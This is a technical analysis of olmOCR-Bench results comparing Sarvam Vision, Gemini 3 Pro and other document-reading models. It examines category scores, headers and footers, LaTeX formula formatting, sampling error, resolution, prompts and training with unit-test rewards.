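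| Category | Sarvam Vision | Gemini 3 Pro | Difference | Effect on the total | Difference in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv maths | 86.5 | 70.6 | +15.9 | +2.0 | +464 |
| Headers and footers | 96.3 | 84.0 | +12.3 | +1.5 | +64 |
| Tables | 88.3 | 84.9 | +3.4 | +0.4 | +32 |
| Multi-column | 82.2 | 79.2 | +3.0 | +0.4 | +21 |
| Old scans | 49.8 | 47.5 | +2.3 | +0.3 | +12 |
| Long tiny text | 91.0 | 90.3 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +3 |
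| Baseline | 99.6 | 99.8 | −0.2 | 0.0 | n/a |
| Old scans with maths | 81.0 | 84.9 | −3.9 | −0.5 | −18 |
| Average | 84.34 | 80.15 | +4.19 | | |

The differences across the eight categories add up to 33.5 points, an average lead of 4.2. Two categories, arXiv maths and headers and footers, account for 28.2 of the 33.5 points. Across the other six, Sarvam Vision averages 82.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 81.1%. Poznanski and colleagues give a margin of about one point either way for most models' totals, so this 0.9-point gap could easily be chance. The full 4.2-point lead is probably too large to be chance.

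Sarvam Vision was slightly ahead in four of those six categories. Its table score fits with the datasets Sarvam built to teach it how cells relate to one another, but the lead is only about 32 tests out of 929. Both models failed about half of the tests on old scans, which include historical letters. Sarvam's launch post shows Sarvam Vision's transcription of one such letter, in which a couple ask an American president for a government job. The text reads fluently, but the model marked the closing words, "Your Obt Servants", as a section heading.

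### Leaving out headers and footers

Sarvam Vision passed about 501 of the 520 header and footer tests in the English split, and Gemini 3 Pro passed about 437. In its roughly 83 failures, Gemini copied text that it should have left out. Poor text recognition can't explain these failures, because a model that garbled a header badly enough would pass.

A system with a layout parser can easily get most of these marks by dropping the blocks that the parser labels as headers or footers, as *IndicOCR* does. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another document reader, also removes headers and footers from competing systems' output before scoring, if those systems label them. Sarvam probably did something similar with its own parser's labels.

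Gemini 3 Pro normally returns a page as continuous text. If a user asks it to transcribe a page, it is likely to include the journal's name at the top unless the prompt says to leave it out. The prompt in EvalScope's version of the benchmark includes the instruction "Remove the headers and footers, but keep references and footnotes."

Even with that instruction, a model has to decide what counts as a footer. One test for the Spanish official notice in the full benchmark requires the output to omit a line giving the web address where the certificate of publication is available. Someone compiling training text would want that line removed, but a clerk checking the notice might need it. The same problem arises in English documents.

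Header scores for other systems show that a layout parser helps but isn't necessary:

| System | Type | Headers and footers | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | Specialised | 96.9 | Sarvam AI |
| olmOCR 2 | Specialised | 96.1 | Poznanski and colleagues |
| DeepSeek OCR 2 | Specialised | 95.6 | Sarvam AI |
| GPT-5.6-sol | General-purpose | 95.4 | *IndicOCR* |
| Gemma-4-31B | General-purpose | 92.9 | *IndicOCR* |
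| Chandra | Specialised | 88.8 | Sarvam AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose | 84.0 | Sarvam AI |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 75.6 | Sarvam AI |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | Specialised | 32.1 | Poznanski and colleagues |

The scores from Poznanski and colleagues are for the full benchmark and the rest are for English pages, so small differences mean little, but large ones are informative. GPT-5.6-sol, from OpenAI, and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, both scored above 90%, so general-purpose models can do well here. OlmOCR 2 scored 96.1% with a single vision-language model that the Allen Institute trained using tests for absent text as rewards.

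The most striking case is Nanonets-OCR2-3B, which had the worst header score in the table from Poznanski and colleagues but the best score on long tiny text, 93.0%. The model evidently reads small print very well and transcribes headers along with everything else.

Some developers want to keep headers, footers and page numbers, and Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026), in *LightOnOCR*, trained a model to do so. They reversed the Allen Institute's reward to favor keeping this text, and left the headers and footers category out of their reported benchmark score. Their objection to removing the text is reasonable for anyone who wants a full record of a page, because the date of an old newspaper may appear only in the header.

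The header score therefore depends mainly on what developers trained or told a system to do. But prompting may not explain all of Gemini's deficit. Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model, scored 83.8% in Sarvam's test, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.9% in the *IndicOCR* table, where Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.6-sol passed 90%. If those last three models had the same prompt, Gemini models seem more likely than the other two to keep headers.

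Leaving out headers still takes some skill, because a system that drops too much will lose titles and body text. Sarvam Vision's good scores on tiny text and multi-column pages suggest that it doesn't often drop too much. But this is a small skill, and it accounts for more than a third of the lead. If Gemini 3 Pro had matched Sarvam Vision in this category, the lead would have been 2.65 points.

### Formulas in new papers and old textbooks

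Sarvam Vision passed about 2,523 of the 2,917 arXiv formula tests, and Gemini 3 Pro passed about 2,059. It is doubtful that Gemini trails because it is worse at reading mathematics. On scans of old math textbooks, where the print is often harder to read, Gemini scored 84.9% and Sarvam Vision 81.0%.

Gemini's lead on the textbooks is shaky by itself, because it amounts to about 18 tests and a few pages could have produced it. However, all nine systems in Sarvam's table fit the same pattern:

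| System | Type | arXiv maths | Old scans with maths | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Vision | Specialised | 86.5 | 81.0 | −5.5 |
| Mistral OCR 3 | Specialised | 85.4 | 68.3 | −17.1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | Specialised | 85.4 | 66.4 | −19.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | Specialised | 85.4 | 66.4 | −19.0 |
| DeepSeek OCR 2 | Specialised | 81.9 | 68.8 | −13.1 |
| Chandra | Specialised | 81.4 | 73.6 | −7.8 |
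| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose | 70.6 | 84.9 | +14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 66.5 | 85.8 | +19.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 61.0 | 75.8 | +14.8 |

Every general-purpose model scored at least 14 points higher on the old textbooks than on the arXiv papers, while every specialised reader scored lower. A model that struggled to recognise mathematical symbols should have more trouble with an old scan than with a clean PDF, so the general-purpose models probably failed many arXiv tests for some other reason.

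A likely one is the way they wrote the formulas down, because a formula can pass only if the benchmark's program can find its LaTeX and draw it. Suppose a page contains the formula *E* = *σT*⁴. These hypothetical outputs show how a model could fail with or without misreading it:

| Output | Did the model read it correctly? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete LaTeX, with markers at both ends | Yes | Pass |
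| "E = σT⁴" in ordinary characters | Yes | Fail, because there is no LaTeX to draw |
| LaTeX with the closing marker missing | Yes | Fail, because the program can't tell where the formula ends |
| LaTeX with a command that KaTeX doesn't support | Yes | Fail, because KaTeX can't draw it |
| Complete LaTeX, but with *T*³ | No | Fail |

The markers, or delimiters, that separate a formula from the surrounding text are usually dollar signs or brackets preceded by backslashes. All four failures lower the score by the same amount, although only the last would mislead a reader.

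Such faults are common enough for developers to train against them. Taghadouini and colleagues rewarded their model for formulas that KaTeX could render, and rejected output with unbalanced delimiters, HTML tags inside formulas, or variables in Markdown italics. Nanonets' *Evaluating OCR to Markdown systems is fundamentally broken* criticises benchmarks for penalising formulas written in ordinary Unicode characters or only partly in LaTeX. Nanonets is not neutral, because it makes the OCR model that scored 32.1% on headers, but its description of the problem fits how the tests work.

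The development of olmOCR 2 provides better evidence that a model's arXiv score can change without much change in how well it reads formulas. Poznanski and colleagues compared two sets of example pages for fine-tuning. The newer set used transcriptions from a different OpenAI model and had more consistent delimiters around formulas. It lowered the arXiv score from 78.6% to 70.8%, while the score on old scans with maths barely changed, from 79.9% to 79.3%. Poznanski and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the delimiters alone can't be responsible, because greater consistency should have helped.

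The team then trained the model further, with unit tests as rewards, and averaged the weights of six training runs. The arXiv score rose 12.2 points to 83.0%, but the score on old scans with maths rose only 3.0 points. Much better symbol recognition should have raised both scores a lot, so the model more likely learned to write formulas in a form that passed the tests. Sarvam's own reinforcement learning could have given Sarvam Vision the same advantage over Gemini 3 Pro.

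Familiarity with arXiv papers may matter too. Developers can generate page images from the papers' public LaTeX and pair them with the exact code for every formula. Taghadouini and colleagues did this for their reader, and Sarvam's training data included scientific literature, though Sarvam hasn't said whether it came from arXiv. Models trained this way would see many modern papers and few pages from old textbooks. That would explain why the two PaddleOCR-VL versions fell 19 points from arXiv papers to old textbooks, but not why Gemini and GPT-5.2 did so much better on the textbooks.

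Flaws in the benchmark may also explain some failures. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for French PDF-to-Markdown Conversion* (Rigal, Dupriez and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 olmOCR-Bench tests that strong models had failed, and attributed more than half of the failures to ambiguities or mistakes in the benchmark's annotations. The sample is small, and it doesn't show how much of this gap comes from faulty tests, which can count against either model. But it is a good reason not to assume that all of Gemini's 858 arXiv failures are misread formulas.

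Sarvam Vision's arXiv score still matters to someone who converts research papers, since they want formulas that display properly and a missing delimiter can spoil a paragraph. However, a better prompt or a short clean-up program might fix many formatting faults, but would do little for a model that couldn't tell a 3 from a 4.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro's higher formula score

Seven months after Sarvam's launch, *IndicOCR* reported results on the English subset of olmOCR-Bench for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model scored 90.5% on arXiv maths, almost 20 points more than Gemini 3 Pro had scored in February and 4 points more than Sarvam Vision.

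| Category | Gemini 3 Pro, February | Gemini 3.1 Pro, September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv maths | 70.6 | 90.5 | +19.9 |
| Multi-column | 79.2 | 81.6 | +2.4 |
| Tables | 84.9 | 87.3 | +2.4 |
| Old scans | 47.5 | 47.0 | −0.5 |
| Old scans with maths | 84.9 | 84.3 | −0.6 |
| Baseline | 99.8 | 99.0 | −0.8 |
| Headers and footers | 84.0 | 82.9 | −1.1 |
| Long tiny text | 90.3 | 88.5 | −1.8 |
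| Average | 80.15 | 82.64 | +2.49 |

The changes in the other seven categories cancel out, so the whole rise in the average comes from arXiv maths.

Google might have improved the model's LaTeX, or Gemini 3 Pro might also have scored about 90% if the IndicOCR team had tested it. Both the model and the tester changed between February and September. The testers may have used different prompts, page images or clean-up steps, and a prompt that asked for every formula in LaTeX with standard delimiters could have a large effect on this category alone. Someone would have to run both Gemini models with the same set-up to separate the two explanations.

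A big improvement in reading formulas is unlikely, because it should also have raised the score on old scans with maths, but that score fell slightly. The remaining explanation is better formatting, which could have come from the model or the prompt.

PaddleOCR-VL's results are a rough check on how closely the two teams' scoring agrees. Version 1.5 scored 85.4% on arXiv maths and 96.9% on headers in Sarvam's table, and version 1.6 scored 85.1% and 96.2% in the later IndicOCR table. The scores of OpenAI's models differ far more, with GPT-5.2 at 61.0% on arXiv maths and 75.6% on headers in Sarvam's table and GPT-5.6-sol at 79.3% and 95.4% in the IndicOCR table. On old scans with maths, however, GPT-5.6-sol scored lower than GPT-5.2, at 64.6% compared with 75.8%. A specialised OCR model usually has a fixed output format, but a general-purpose model's format depends heavily on its instructions,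 so its score is more likely to change with the tester.

Sarvam Vision's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 1.7 points, and nearly all of it comes from headers and footers. Without that category, both models average 82.6%. Sarvam Vision's scores in the later table match its February scores in every category, so the IndicOCR team probably copied them instead of testing the model again. If so, even this comparison uses results from two test set-ups.

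### How the weighting changes the lead

The official score gives the 520 header tests the same total weight as the 2,917 arXiv tests. Averaging the same results in other ways changes the size of the lead considerably. The leads below come from the unrounded averages.

| What goes into the average | Sarvam Vision | Gemini 3 Pro | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight categories equally | 84.3 | 80.2 | 4.2 |
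| All except headers and footers | 82.6 | 79.6 | 3.0 |
| All except arXiv maths | 84.0 | 81.5 | 2.5 |
| All except those two | 82.0 | 81.1 | 0.9 |
| Tables, multi-column, old scans and tiny text | 77.8 | 75.5 | 2.4 |
| Every test equally, without the baseline check | 84.0 | 75.1 | 8.9 |

Sarvam Vision leads in every row. Giving each test equal weight more than doubles its lead, to 8.9 points, or 8.8 with the full benchmark's test counts. With this weighting, formulas from arXiv make up 45% of the tests and account for 7.2 points of the lead. Sarvam used the official average, which produces a much smaller lead, so its choice of average did not flatter its model.

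The best weighting of the categories depends on the documents. A publisher converting research papers should give the most weight to arXiv maths, but should first check whether a more precise prompt closes the gap. An office with few formulas would learn more from the scores on tables, multi-column pages, old scans and tiny text, where Sarvam Vision leads by 2.4 points. Gemini 3 Pro scores slightly higher on old mathematics textbooks, though the sample is small.

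## How much does the score depend on how the test is run?

Sarvam Vision's 4.2-point lead is too large to be due to chance in which pages the benchmark includes. But test settings can change a score by more than 4.2 points, especially for a general-purpose model. Two testers' results for Gemini 3 Pro differ by about 8 points.

| Source of variation | Approximate size, in points of the total |
|---|---|
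| Choice of pages and tests | ±1.4 on the lead |
| Rendering resolution | 2 to 2.4 |
| Who runs a specialised reader | 1 to 6 |
| Who runs Gemini 3 Pro | 8 |
| Wrong or overly strict tests | 1 off the lead |
| Training with unit tests as rewards | 4 |

### Sampling error

Most olmOCR-Bench scores come with a margin of about one point, which estimates how much the score would change if the test used different pages of the same kinds. For example, *Youtu-Parsing* (2026), which describes another specialised reader, reports 80.5 ± 0.9, and the developers of PaddleOCR-VL report 80.0 ± 1.0.

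The standard error of a total depends on the pass rate $p_c$ and the number of tests $n_c$ in each category:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{1}{8}\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{8}\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}}$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin. The test counts in *olmOCR-bench (English Only)* give a margin of 0.93 points for Sarvam Vision and 1.00 for Gemini 3 Pro. The published margins are about the same size, so they are probably 95% margins too.

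Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller categories. Sarvam Vision passed about half of the 526 tests on old scans, and that category contributes a third of the variance in its overall score. ArXiv maths, with 2,917 tests, contributes only 3%.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both scores have error. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(0.93² + 1.00²), or about 1.4 points. The lead is therefore 4.2 ± 1.4 points, or between 2.8 and 5.6. The same calculation for Youtu-Parsing and PaddleOCR-VL gives a difference of 0.5 ± 1.3 points, so their scores are effectively tied.

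The 1.4 could be too high, because both models took the same tests. An unusually hard page lowers both scores and affects the difference less. Comparing the models test by test would account for this, but Sarvam's launch post has only category averages.

The margin on the lead could also be too low, because tests on the same page tend to pass or fail together. One blurred page can make a dozen tests fail, and the category of old scans with maths has 458 tests on only 36 pages. At the extreme, every test on a page would have the same result, and $n_c$ would be the number of pages. The margin would then be 3.5 points, which is still less than 4.2.

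Sampling error can't explain the lead, then. But the ±1 margin accounts only for the choice of pages, so a tester who uses a bad prompt will get a misleading score with the same margin.

### Rendering resolution

A PDF page has no fixed size in pixels, so the tester has to choose one when turning the page into an image. The model then converts the image into tokens. In the 4-billion-parameter model behind OCRia-1, each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. At 150 dots per inch, that square holds three or four characters of ordinary 10-point text, or about twenty characters of 4-point text.

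*OCRia-1 Technical Report* gives results for the same model with different numbers of image tokens per page:

| Image tokens per page | Page image | Total | Long tiny text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 266 | 1,288 pixels on the long side, then shrunk | 45.7 | 7.9 |
| 532 | 1,288 pixels, then shrunk | 67.2 | 36.9 |
| 1,240 | 1,288 pixels | 83.5 | 92.3 |
| 2,268 | 1,288 pixels, then enlarged | 84.4 | 93.9 |
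| 2,451 | 1,822 pixels | 85.9 | 94.2 |

Roughly doubling the number of tokens, from 1,240 to 2,451, added 2.4 points. Enlarging the 1,288-pixel image added 0.9 of those points. The enlarged image contained no new detail, but it gave the model more tokens for each letter. Rendering the page more sharply added the other 1.5 points.

Chandra OCR 2 and LightOnOCR-3 also gained 2 points each when the OCRia-1 team rendered the pages at 212 dots per inch. The benchmark's usual size of 1,288 pixels is about 117 dots per inch for a letter-size page. According to Poznanski and colleagues, the Allen Institute chose that size for olmOCR 2 as a compromise between accuracy and speed. Many models can therefore do better with larger images.

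Sarvam's launch post doesn't give the resolution of the page images either model received. If Sarvam Vision got sharper images than Gemini 3 Pro, that could account for about half of its lead. Resolution is unlikely to account for a larger share, because very small images lower scores most on tiny text, where Gemini scored 90.3%, only 0.7 points below Sarvam Vision.

### Developers' figures and outsiders' reruns

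The OCRia-1 team also ran six competing readers at 1,288 pixels. Every one scored lower than in its developers' published results:

| System | Developers' figure | OCRia-1 team's rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | 87.6 | 83.2 | −4.4 |
| LightOnOCR-3 | 86.3 | 82.1 | −4.2 |
| Chandra OCR 2 | 85.8 | 81.2 | −4.6 |
| dots.mocr | 83.9 | 80.1 | −3.8 |
| Surya OCR 2 | 83.3 | 77.6 | −5.7 |
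| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 75.2 | 73.4 | −1.8 |

The average drop is 4.1 points. Resolution probably explains some of it, but raising the resolution recovered only about 2 of the 4.6 points Chandra OCR 2 lost. Differences in prompts, output clean-up or software must account for the rest.

The team works for LlamaIndex and was testing its competitors, so it had little reason to get the best scores from their models. To its credit, it used the developers' higher figures in its main comparison. The report also gives two different totals for the team's own model, OCRia-1. They are 84.6 and 83.5, both at 1,288 pixels, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

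These reruns are a reason to be cautious about Sarvam's comparison. Sarvam, not Google, ran the test that gave Gemini 3 Pro 80.2%, and it also tested its own model, which scored 84.3%. If developers typically report scores about 4 points higher for their own models than outsiders do, that alone could produce a lead of this size. Six systems rerun by one tester are not enough to show that a 4-point gap is typical, and Sarvam may have tested Gemini more carefully.

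One way to check how carefully Sarvam AI ran the test is to compare its results for other specialised OCR models with the results their developers reported. Poznanski and colleagues list the developers' figures for Chandra and PaddleOCR-VL on the full benchmark, whereas Sarvam AI tested both models on the English split.

| Category | Chandra, Sarvam | Chandra, developers | PaddleOCR-VL, Sarvam | PaddleOCR-VL, developers |
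|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scans with maths | 73.6 | 80.3 | 66.4 | 71.0 |
| Long tiny text | 91.9 | 92.3 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Old scans | 49.2 | 50.4 | 38.8 | 37.8 |
| arXiv maths | 81.4 | 82.2 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| Headers and footers | 88.8 | 90.8 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Multi-column | 82.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 79.9 |
| Tables | 88.2 | 88.0 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Baseline | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Average | 82.0 | 83.1 | 79.2 | 80.0 |

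Sarvam's totals are 1.2 points lower for Chandra and 0.8 points lower for PaddleOCR-VL. The language filter isn't the reason, because it removed nothing from the three categories that lower each total by about 1 point (old scans with maths, long tiny text and old scans). In the four categories that lost pages, the differences nearly cancel out.

So Sarvam's testing lowered these two competitors' scores by about a point, assuming it used the same versions as their developers did. This is much less than the drops in the OCRia-1 team's reruns. But a specialised reader normally comes with a recommended prompt and settings, and Gemini 3 Pro does not, so it is easier for a tester to set Gemini up badly.

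### Prompts and output format

Sarvam's launch post refers readers to a GitHub repository for details of the evaluation. The post itself doesn't specify the prompt Sarvam used for Gemini 3 Pro, how much reasoning the model did before answering, or whether Sarvam cleaned up the output. Results from other testers show how much such choices can affect the score when combined.

Nanonets' *Intelligent Document Processing Leaderboard* includes both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Interfaze's *Complex document processing* includes Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies sell products that compete with Gemini at reading documents. Here are their results beside Sarvam's, with Nanonets' category scores from its olmOCR-Bench page:

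| Category | 3 Pro, Sarvam | 3 Pro, Nanonets | 3 Flash, Sarvam | 3 Flash, Nanonets | 3 Flash, Interfaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv maths | 70.6 | 87.1 | 66.5 | 80.1 | 78.6 |
| Headers and footers | 84.0 | 26.7 | 83.8 | 27.4 | 93.4 |
| Long tiny text | 90.3 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 90.3 | 79.5 |
| Multi-column | 79.2 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Old scans | 47.5 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 45.8 | 33.9 |
| Old scans with maths | 84.9 | 75.1 | 85.8 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
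| Tables | 84.9 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| Average of these seven | 77.3 | 67.7 | 74.3 | 65.3 | 72.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro's seven-category average differs by 9.6 points between the two tests. If the model does equally well on the baseline check in both, its official total would differ by about 8.4 points.

The headers and footers category accounts for 7.2 of those 8.4 points. Sarvam's English filter can't explain such a large difference. Even if Gemini had failed all 240 header tests that Sarvam removed, its 84.0% on the English split would have fallen only to 57.5% on the full set, not to 26.7%. Nanonets probably either didn't tell the model to leave out headers or didn't remove them afterwards.

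The arXiv maths result matters more for judging Sarvam's claim. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.1% in Nanonets' test, slightly more than Sarvam Vision's 86.5%. Gemini 3 Flash also did much better in both of the other tests than in Sarvam's. The filter removed only ten arXiv tests, so something in Sarvam's set-up probably lowered the Gemini models' scores, most likely the way they wrote out formulas.

A change in set-up probably also explains most of the 20-point rise to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in *IndicOCR*. When Nanonets tested both versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% on arXiv maths, nearly 13 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro.

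Replacing Gemini 3 Pro's 70.6% with 87.1% would raise its total in Sarvam's table to 82.2% and cut Sarvam Vision's lead to 2.1 points. If Gemini 3 Pro also matched the 93.4% that Gemini 3 Flash scored on headers in Interfaze's test, the lead would be about 1 point, within the margin of sampling error.

But this combines the best parts of several tests, and none of these testers got both results from Gemini 3 Pro in the same test. A prompt that helps in one category can hurt in another. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher on tables and old scans with maths in Sarvam's set-up than in Nanonets'. Sarvam's averages for the two Gemini models are also the highest in the table, so there is no sign that Sarvam tried to make them look bad.

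Totals from different websites are hard to compare even when the same company publishes them. Nanonets lists Gemini 3 Pro at 67.7 on its olmOCR-Bench page, at 77.7 on the leaderboard's front page and at 73.5 in another ranking. The 67.7 total excludes the baseline category.

Changing the prompt alone can move a model's score by several points. *dots.ocr* (2025) reports that Gemini Flash 2, a model from 2024, scored 57.8% with an ordinary prompt and 63.8% with an "anchored" prompt, which includes text taken from the PDF file. Its arXiv maths score rose by 22.4 points, but its score on long tiny text fell by 12.9. The first version of olmOCR, which was trained for document parsing, gained only 0.8 points overall from anchoring.

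Specialised readers can still be sensitive to other settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. OlmOCR originally used a temperature of 0.8. Poznanski and colleagues changed it to start at 0.1 and rise only if the model got stuck and failed to finish, which raised the score from 68.2% to 72.8%. They also found that they had ordered the image and text instructions differently when running the model than when training it. Fixing this added another 3.0 points.

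Temperature probably matters less for Gemini 3 Pro. In tests on French documents, Rigal and colleagues found that higher temperatures badly worsened the results of small specialised models but had little effect on larger ones. More reasoning also made little difference in most categories, although it noticeably helped Gemini's Flash models. If the same holds for English pages, the prompt and the clean-up of the output are more likely to cause a large error in Gemini 3 Pro's score than the temperature or reasoning setting.

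### Errors in the answer key

Some tests have wrong expected answers, so a model can fail them by reading the page correctly. Rigal and colleagues checked 59 failures by hand and attributed 28 (47%) to the model and 18 (31%) to the benchmark. The other 13 were ambiguous, for example because a table could reasonably be structured in more than one way.

The paper doesn't name the models or explain how the team picked the failures. Some tests appear twice in its list, which suggests that the team pooled results from several models. The shares are therefore rough.

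Nine of the 18 benchmark errors were in long tiny text, six in multi-column pages and three in tables. At least four of the nine in tiny text seem to come from a single page. None were in old scans, where 12 of the 15 failures were model errors. Most of the table failures were also model errors, usually because the model hadn't produced a table at all.

Bad tests change the lead only if they lower one model's score more than the other's. If the audit's shares apply equally to Sarvam Vision and Gemini 3 Pro in these four categories, excusing the failures caused by benchmark errors would raise Sarvam Vision's total by about 2.5 points and Gemini's by about 2.9, shrinking the lead by 0.4 points. Excusing the ambiguous cases too would shrink it by 0.6 points in total.

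Most of Sarvam Vision's lead comes from arXiv maths and headers and footers. The audit includes no failures from either category, so it can't show how many of those tests are faulty. The OCRia-1 report has some evidence on formulas. OCRia-1 failed 440 arXiv tests, but in 143 of them its formula looked the same as the correct one when drawn and only the LaTeX differed from what the test expected. Counting those formulas as correct would raise its arXiv score from 85.0% to 89.9%, and its total by 0.6 points.

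Gemini 3 Pro failed more than twice as many arXiv tests as Sarvam Vision, so no longer counting such formulas as failures would probably raise its score more. If a third of each model's failures were of this kind, as with OCRia-1, the lead would shrink by about 0.6 points. Correcting the errors from the audit as well would bring the reduction to about 1 point. The real share for Gemini could be higher or lower, because models differ in how they write LaTeX.

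Better test design can avoid many of these problems. For their own French benchmark, Rigal and colleagues removed differences in spacing, punctuation and formatting before comparing texts, with rules suited to each category. They blamed the model for 61 of the 62 failures they checked. They were judging their own benchmark, but the difference from olmOCR-Bench is very large.

### Training with the same kind of test

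A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on tests like the benchmark's. The Allen Institute did this openly with olmOCR 2. Its announcement, also titled *olmOCR 2*, says "that same check can both supervise training and score evaluation."

Manual tests would have been too slow to produce in the numbers that training needs, so Poznanski and colleagues automated the work:

1. They picked real pages that are hard to read, such as pages of arXiv papers full of formulas.
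2. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, analysed each page's layout and wrote an HTML page that looked like it. It then compared the two and improved its version.
3. A program turned the HTML into a page image for olmOCR to read.
4. The program wrote tests from the HTML. Headers became absence tests, formulas became formula tests, and randomly chosen cells became table tests.

Claude's reading mistakes don't make these tests wrong. If it misreads a number on the original page, the new page shows the misread number and the test checks for that same number. The team made 2,186 pages with 30,381 tests for about $0.12 per page, or roughly $260 in total.

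During training, olmOCR transcribed each page 28 times. The reward for each transcription was mainly the share of the page's tests it passed, so passing four of six earned 0.67. The model also got small rewards for ending its output properly and for including information about the page, such as its language.

The model's olmOCR-Bench score rose from 78.3% before this stage to 82.4% after it, a gain of 4.1 points, which is almost exactly the size of Sarvam Vision's lead. Apart from the large gain on arXiv formulas, tables improved the most, from 77.9% to 84.9%. The paper doesn't separate the effect of this stage from the effect of averaging the weights of six training runs, so some of the 4.1 points may come from the averaging.

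Other developers have adopted the idea. LightOnOCR's training used the Allen Institute's unit tests, and one of the 34 parts of OCRia-1's reward is a pass rate modelled on olmOCR-Bench.

Sarvam hasn't said whether its "verifiable rewards" included such tests, and the phrase could describe many kinds of reward. For example, the first Infinity-Parser learned from rewards for whole-page edit distance, the number of paragraphs and reading order. Infinity-Parser2 used a different measure for each of eight tasks.

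Sarvam Vision's high score on arXiv maths also doesn't show whether it was trained on unit tests like the benchmark's, because a model can evidently do well without such training. Infinity-Parser scored 84.4% in that category and 82.5% overall, and its developers' description of its rewards doesn't include unit tests.

Training with unit tests is fair as long as the developer keeps the benchmark's pages out of the training data. But the model also learns the benchmark's conventions, such as which form of LaTeX to use and which text to leave out. Google had less reason to teach Gemini 3 Pro those conventions, because many of its users want a page transcribed differently.

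OlmOCR 2's results on ParseBench, a benchmark of business documents, show how closely a model's abilities can follow its training. In the OCRia-1 team's tests, it scored 84% for text content and 73% for tables, but 14% for charts and 2% for text formatting such as bold and italics. OlmOCR-Bench doesn't test charts or formatting, so olmOCR 2 would have received little reward for either in training.

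## How does it rank against other document readers?

Sarvam Vision scored highest of the nine systems that Sarvam tested in February. Chandra, a specialised document reader from Datalab, came second with 82.0%. By October, developers had reported scores above 84.3% for at least four newer readers, but those scores were for the whole benchmark rather than just its English pages.

These are the averages of the category scores that Sarvam AI published:

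| System | Type | Total | Categories led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Vision | Specialised | 84.3 | arXiv maths, old scans, tables |
| Chandra | Specialised | 82.0 | Long tiny text |
| Mistral OCR 3 | Specialised | 81.7 | Baseline |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose | 80.2 | None |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | Specialised | 79.3 | Headers and footers (tied) |
| PaddleOCR-VL | Specialised | 79.2 | Headers and footers (tied) |
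| DeepSeek OCR 2 | Specialised | 78.8 | Multi-column |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 77.5 | Old scans with maths |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 69.8 | None |

Sarvam Vision led three categories, but never by more than 1.1 points. It came first mainly because it had no category where it was weak relative to the other systems. A system with the best score in every category would have scored 85.3% overall, one point more. The other specialised readers were less consistent across categories. DeepSeek OCR 2, for example, had the best score on multi-column pages and the worst on old scans, at 33.7%.

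Sarvam Vision's lead over Gemini 3 Pro came from arXiv formulas and headers, but its lead over the specialised readers came more from old scans with maths, where it scored 81.0% and they scored between 66.4% and 73.6%. That category accounts for more than half of its lead over Mistral OCR 3 and about two-fifths of its lead over Chandra. The category has only 36 pages, so it is a weak basis for a ranking. Still, with Chandra's score in that category, Sarvam Vision would have totalled 83.4% and stayed first.

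Sarvam Vision's 2.4-point lead over Chandra may be overstated. Datalab's own figure for Chandra would cut the lead to 1.2 points, which is within sampling error. Sarvam also left out olmOCR 2, a natural system to include, which Datalab's *Chandra OCR* lists at 82.4%. Sarvam Vision was probably the best of these readers in February, but only by about a point.

### Why small models do well

Document parsing is easier for a model than most other work because the answer is already on the page. A model can transcribe a table of crop yields without knowing anything about farming. It has to recognise the characters, work out the structure and write both down in the expected format.

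*OCRia-1 Technical Report* shows how quickly a small model can learn to read documents. The OCRia-1 team started from Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which scored 71.0% on olmOCR-Bench. Fine-tuning it on 30,000 pages raised the score to 80.5%, and the finished OCRia-1, trained with more data and reinforcement learning, scored 83.5% in the team's comparison.

Most of that gain probably came from learning what to write rather than from seeing the page better. The team trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify characters from the numbers inside the model. After fine-tuning, the probes' accuracy on the vision side stayed within 3 percentage points of the original model's, but it rose by up to 6 points in the part that writes the text, so the model may also have become slightly better at reading.

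Another of the team's experiments suggests why a larger language model might not help much with small print. The team gave the model degraded page images, then replaced their image tokens with tokens from clean pages just before they reached the part that writes text. This restored all the lost quality. That part therefore worked well when its input was good, and making it bigger wouldn't recover details already missing from the image tokens.

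A specialised reader's size is a poor guide to its score. The release notes *Chandra OCR 2* report that Datalab cut its model from 9 billion parameters to 4 billion while raising its score from 83.1% to 85.9%. Surya OCR 2 is even smaller, with 650 million parameters, and scored 83.3%, according to Datalab's *surya-ocr-2*. It is about a fifth of Sarvam Vision's size and scored one point lower.

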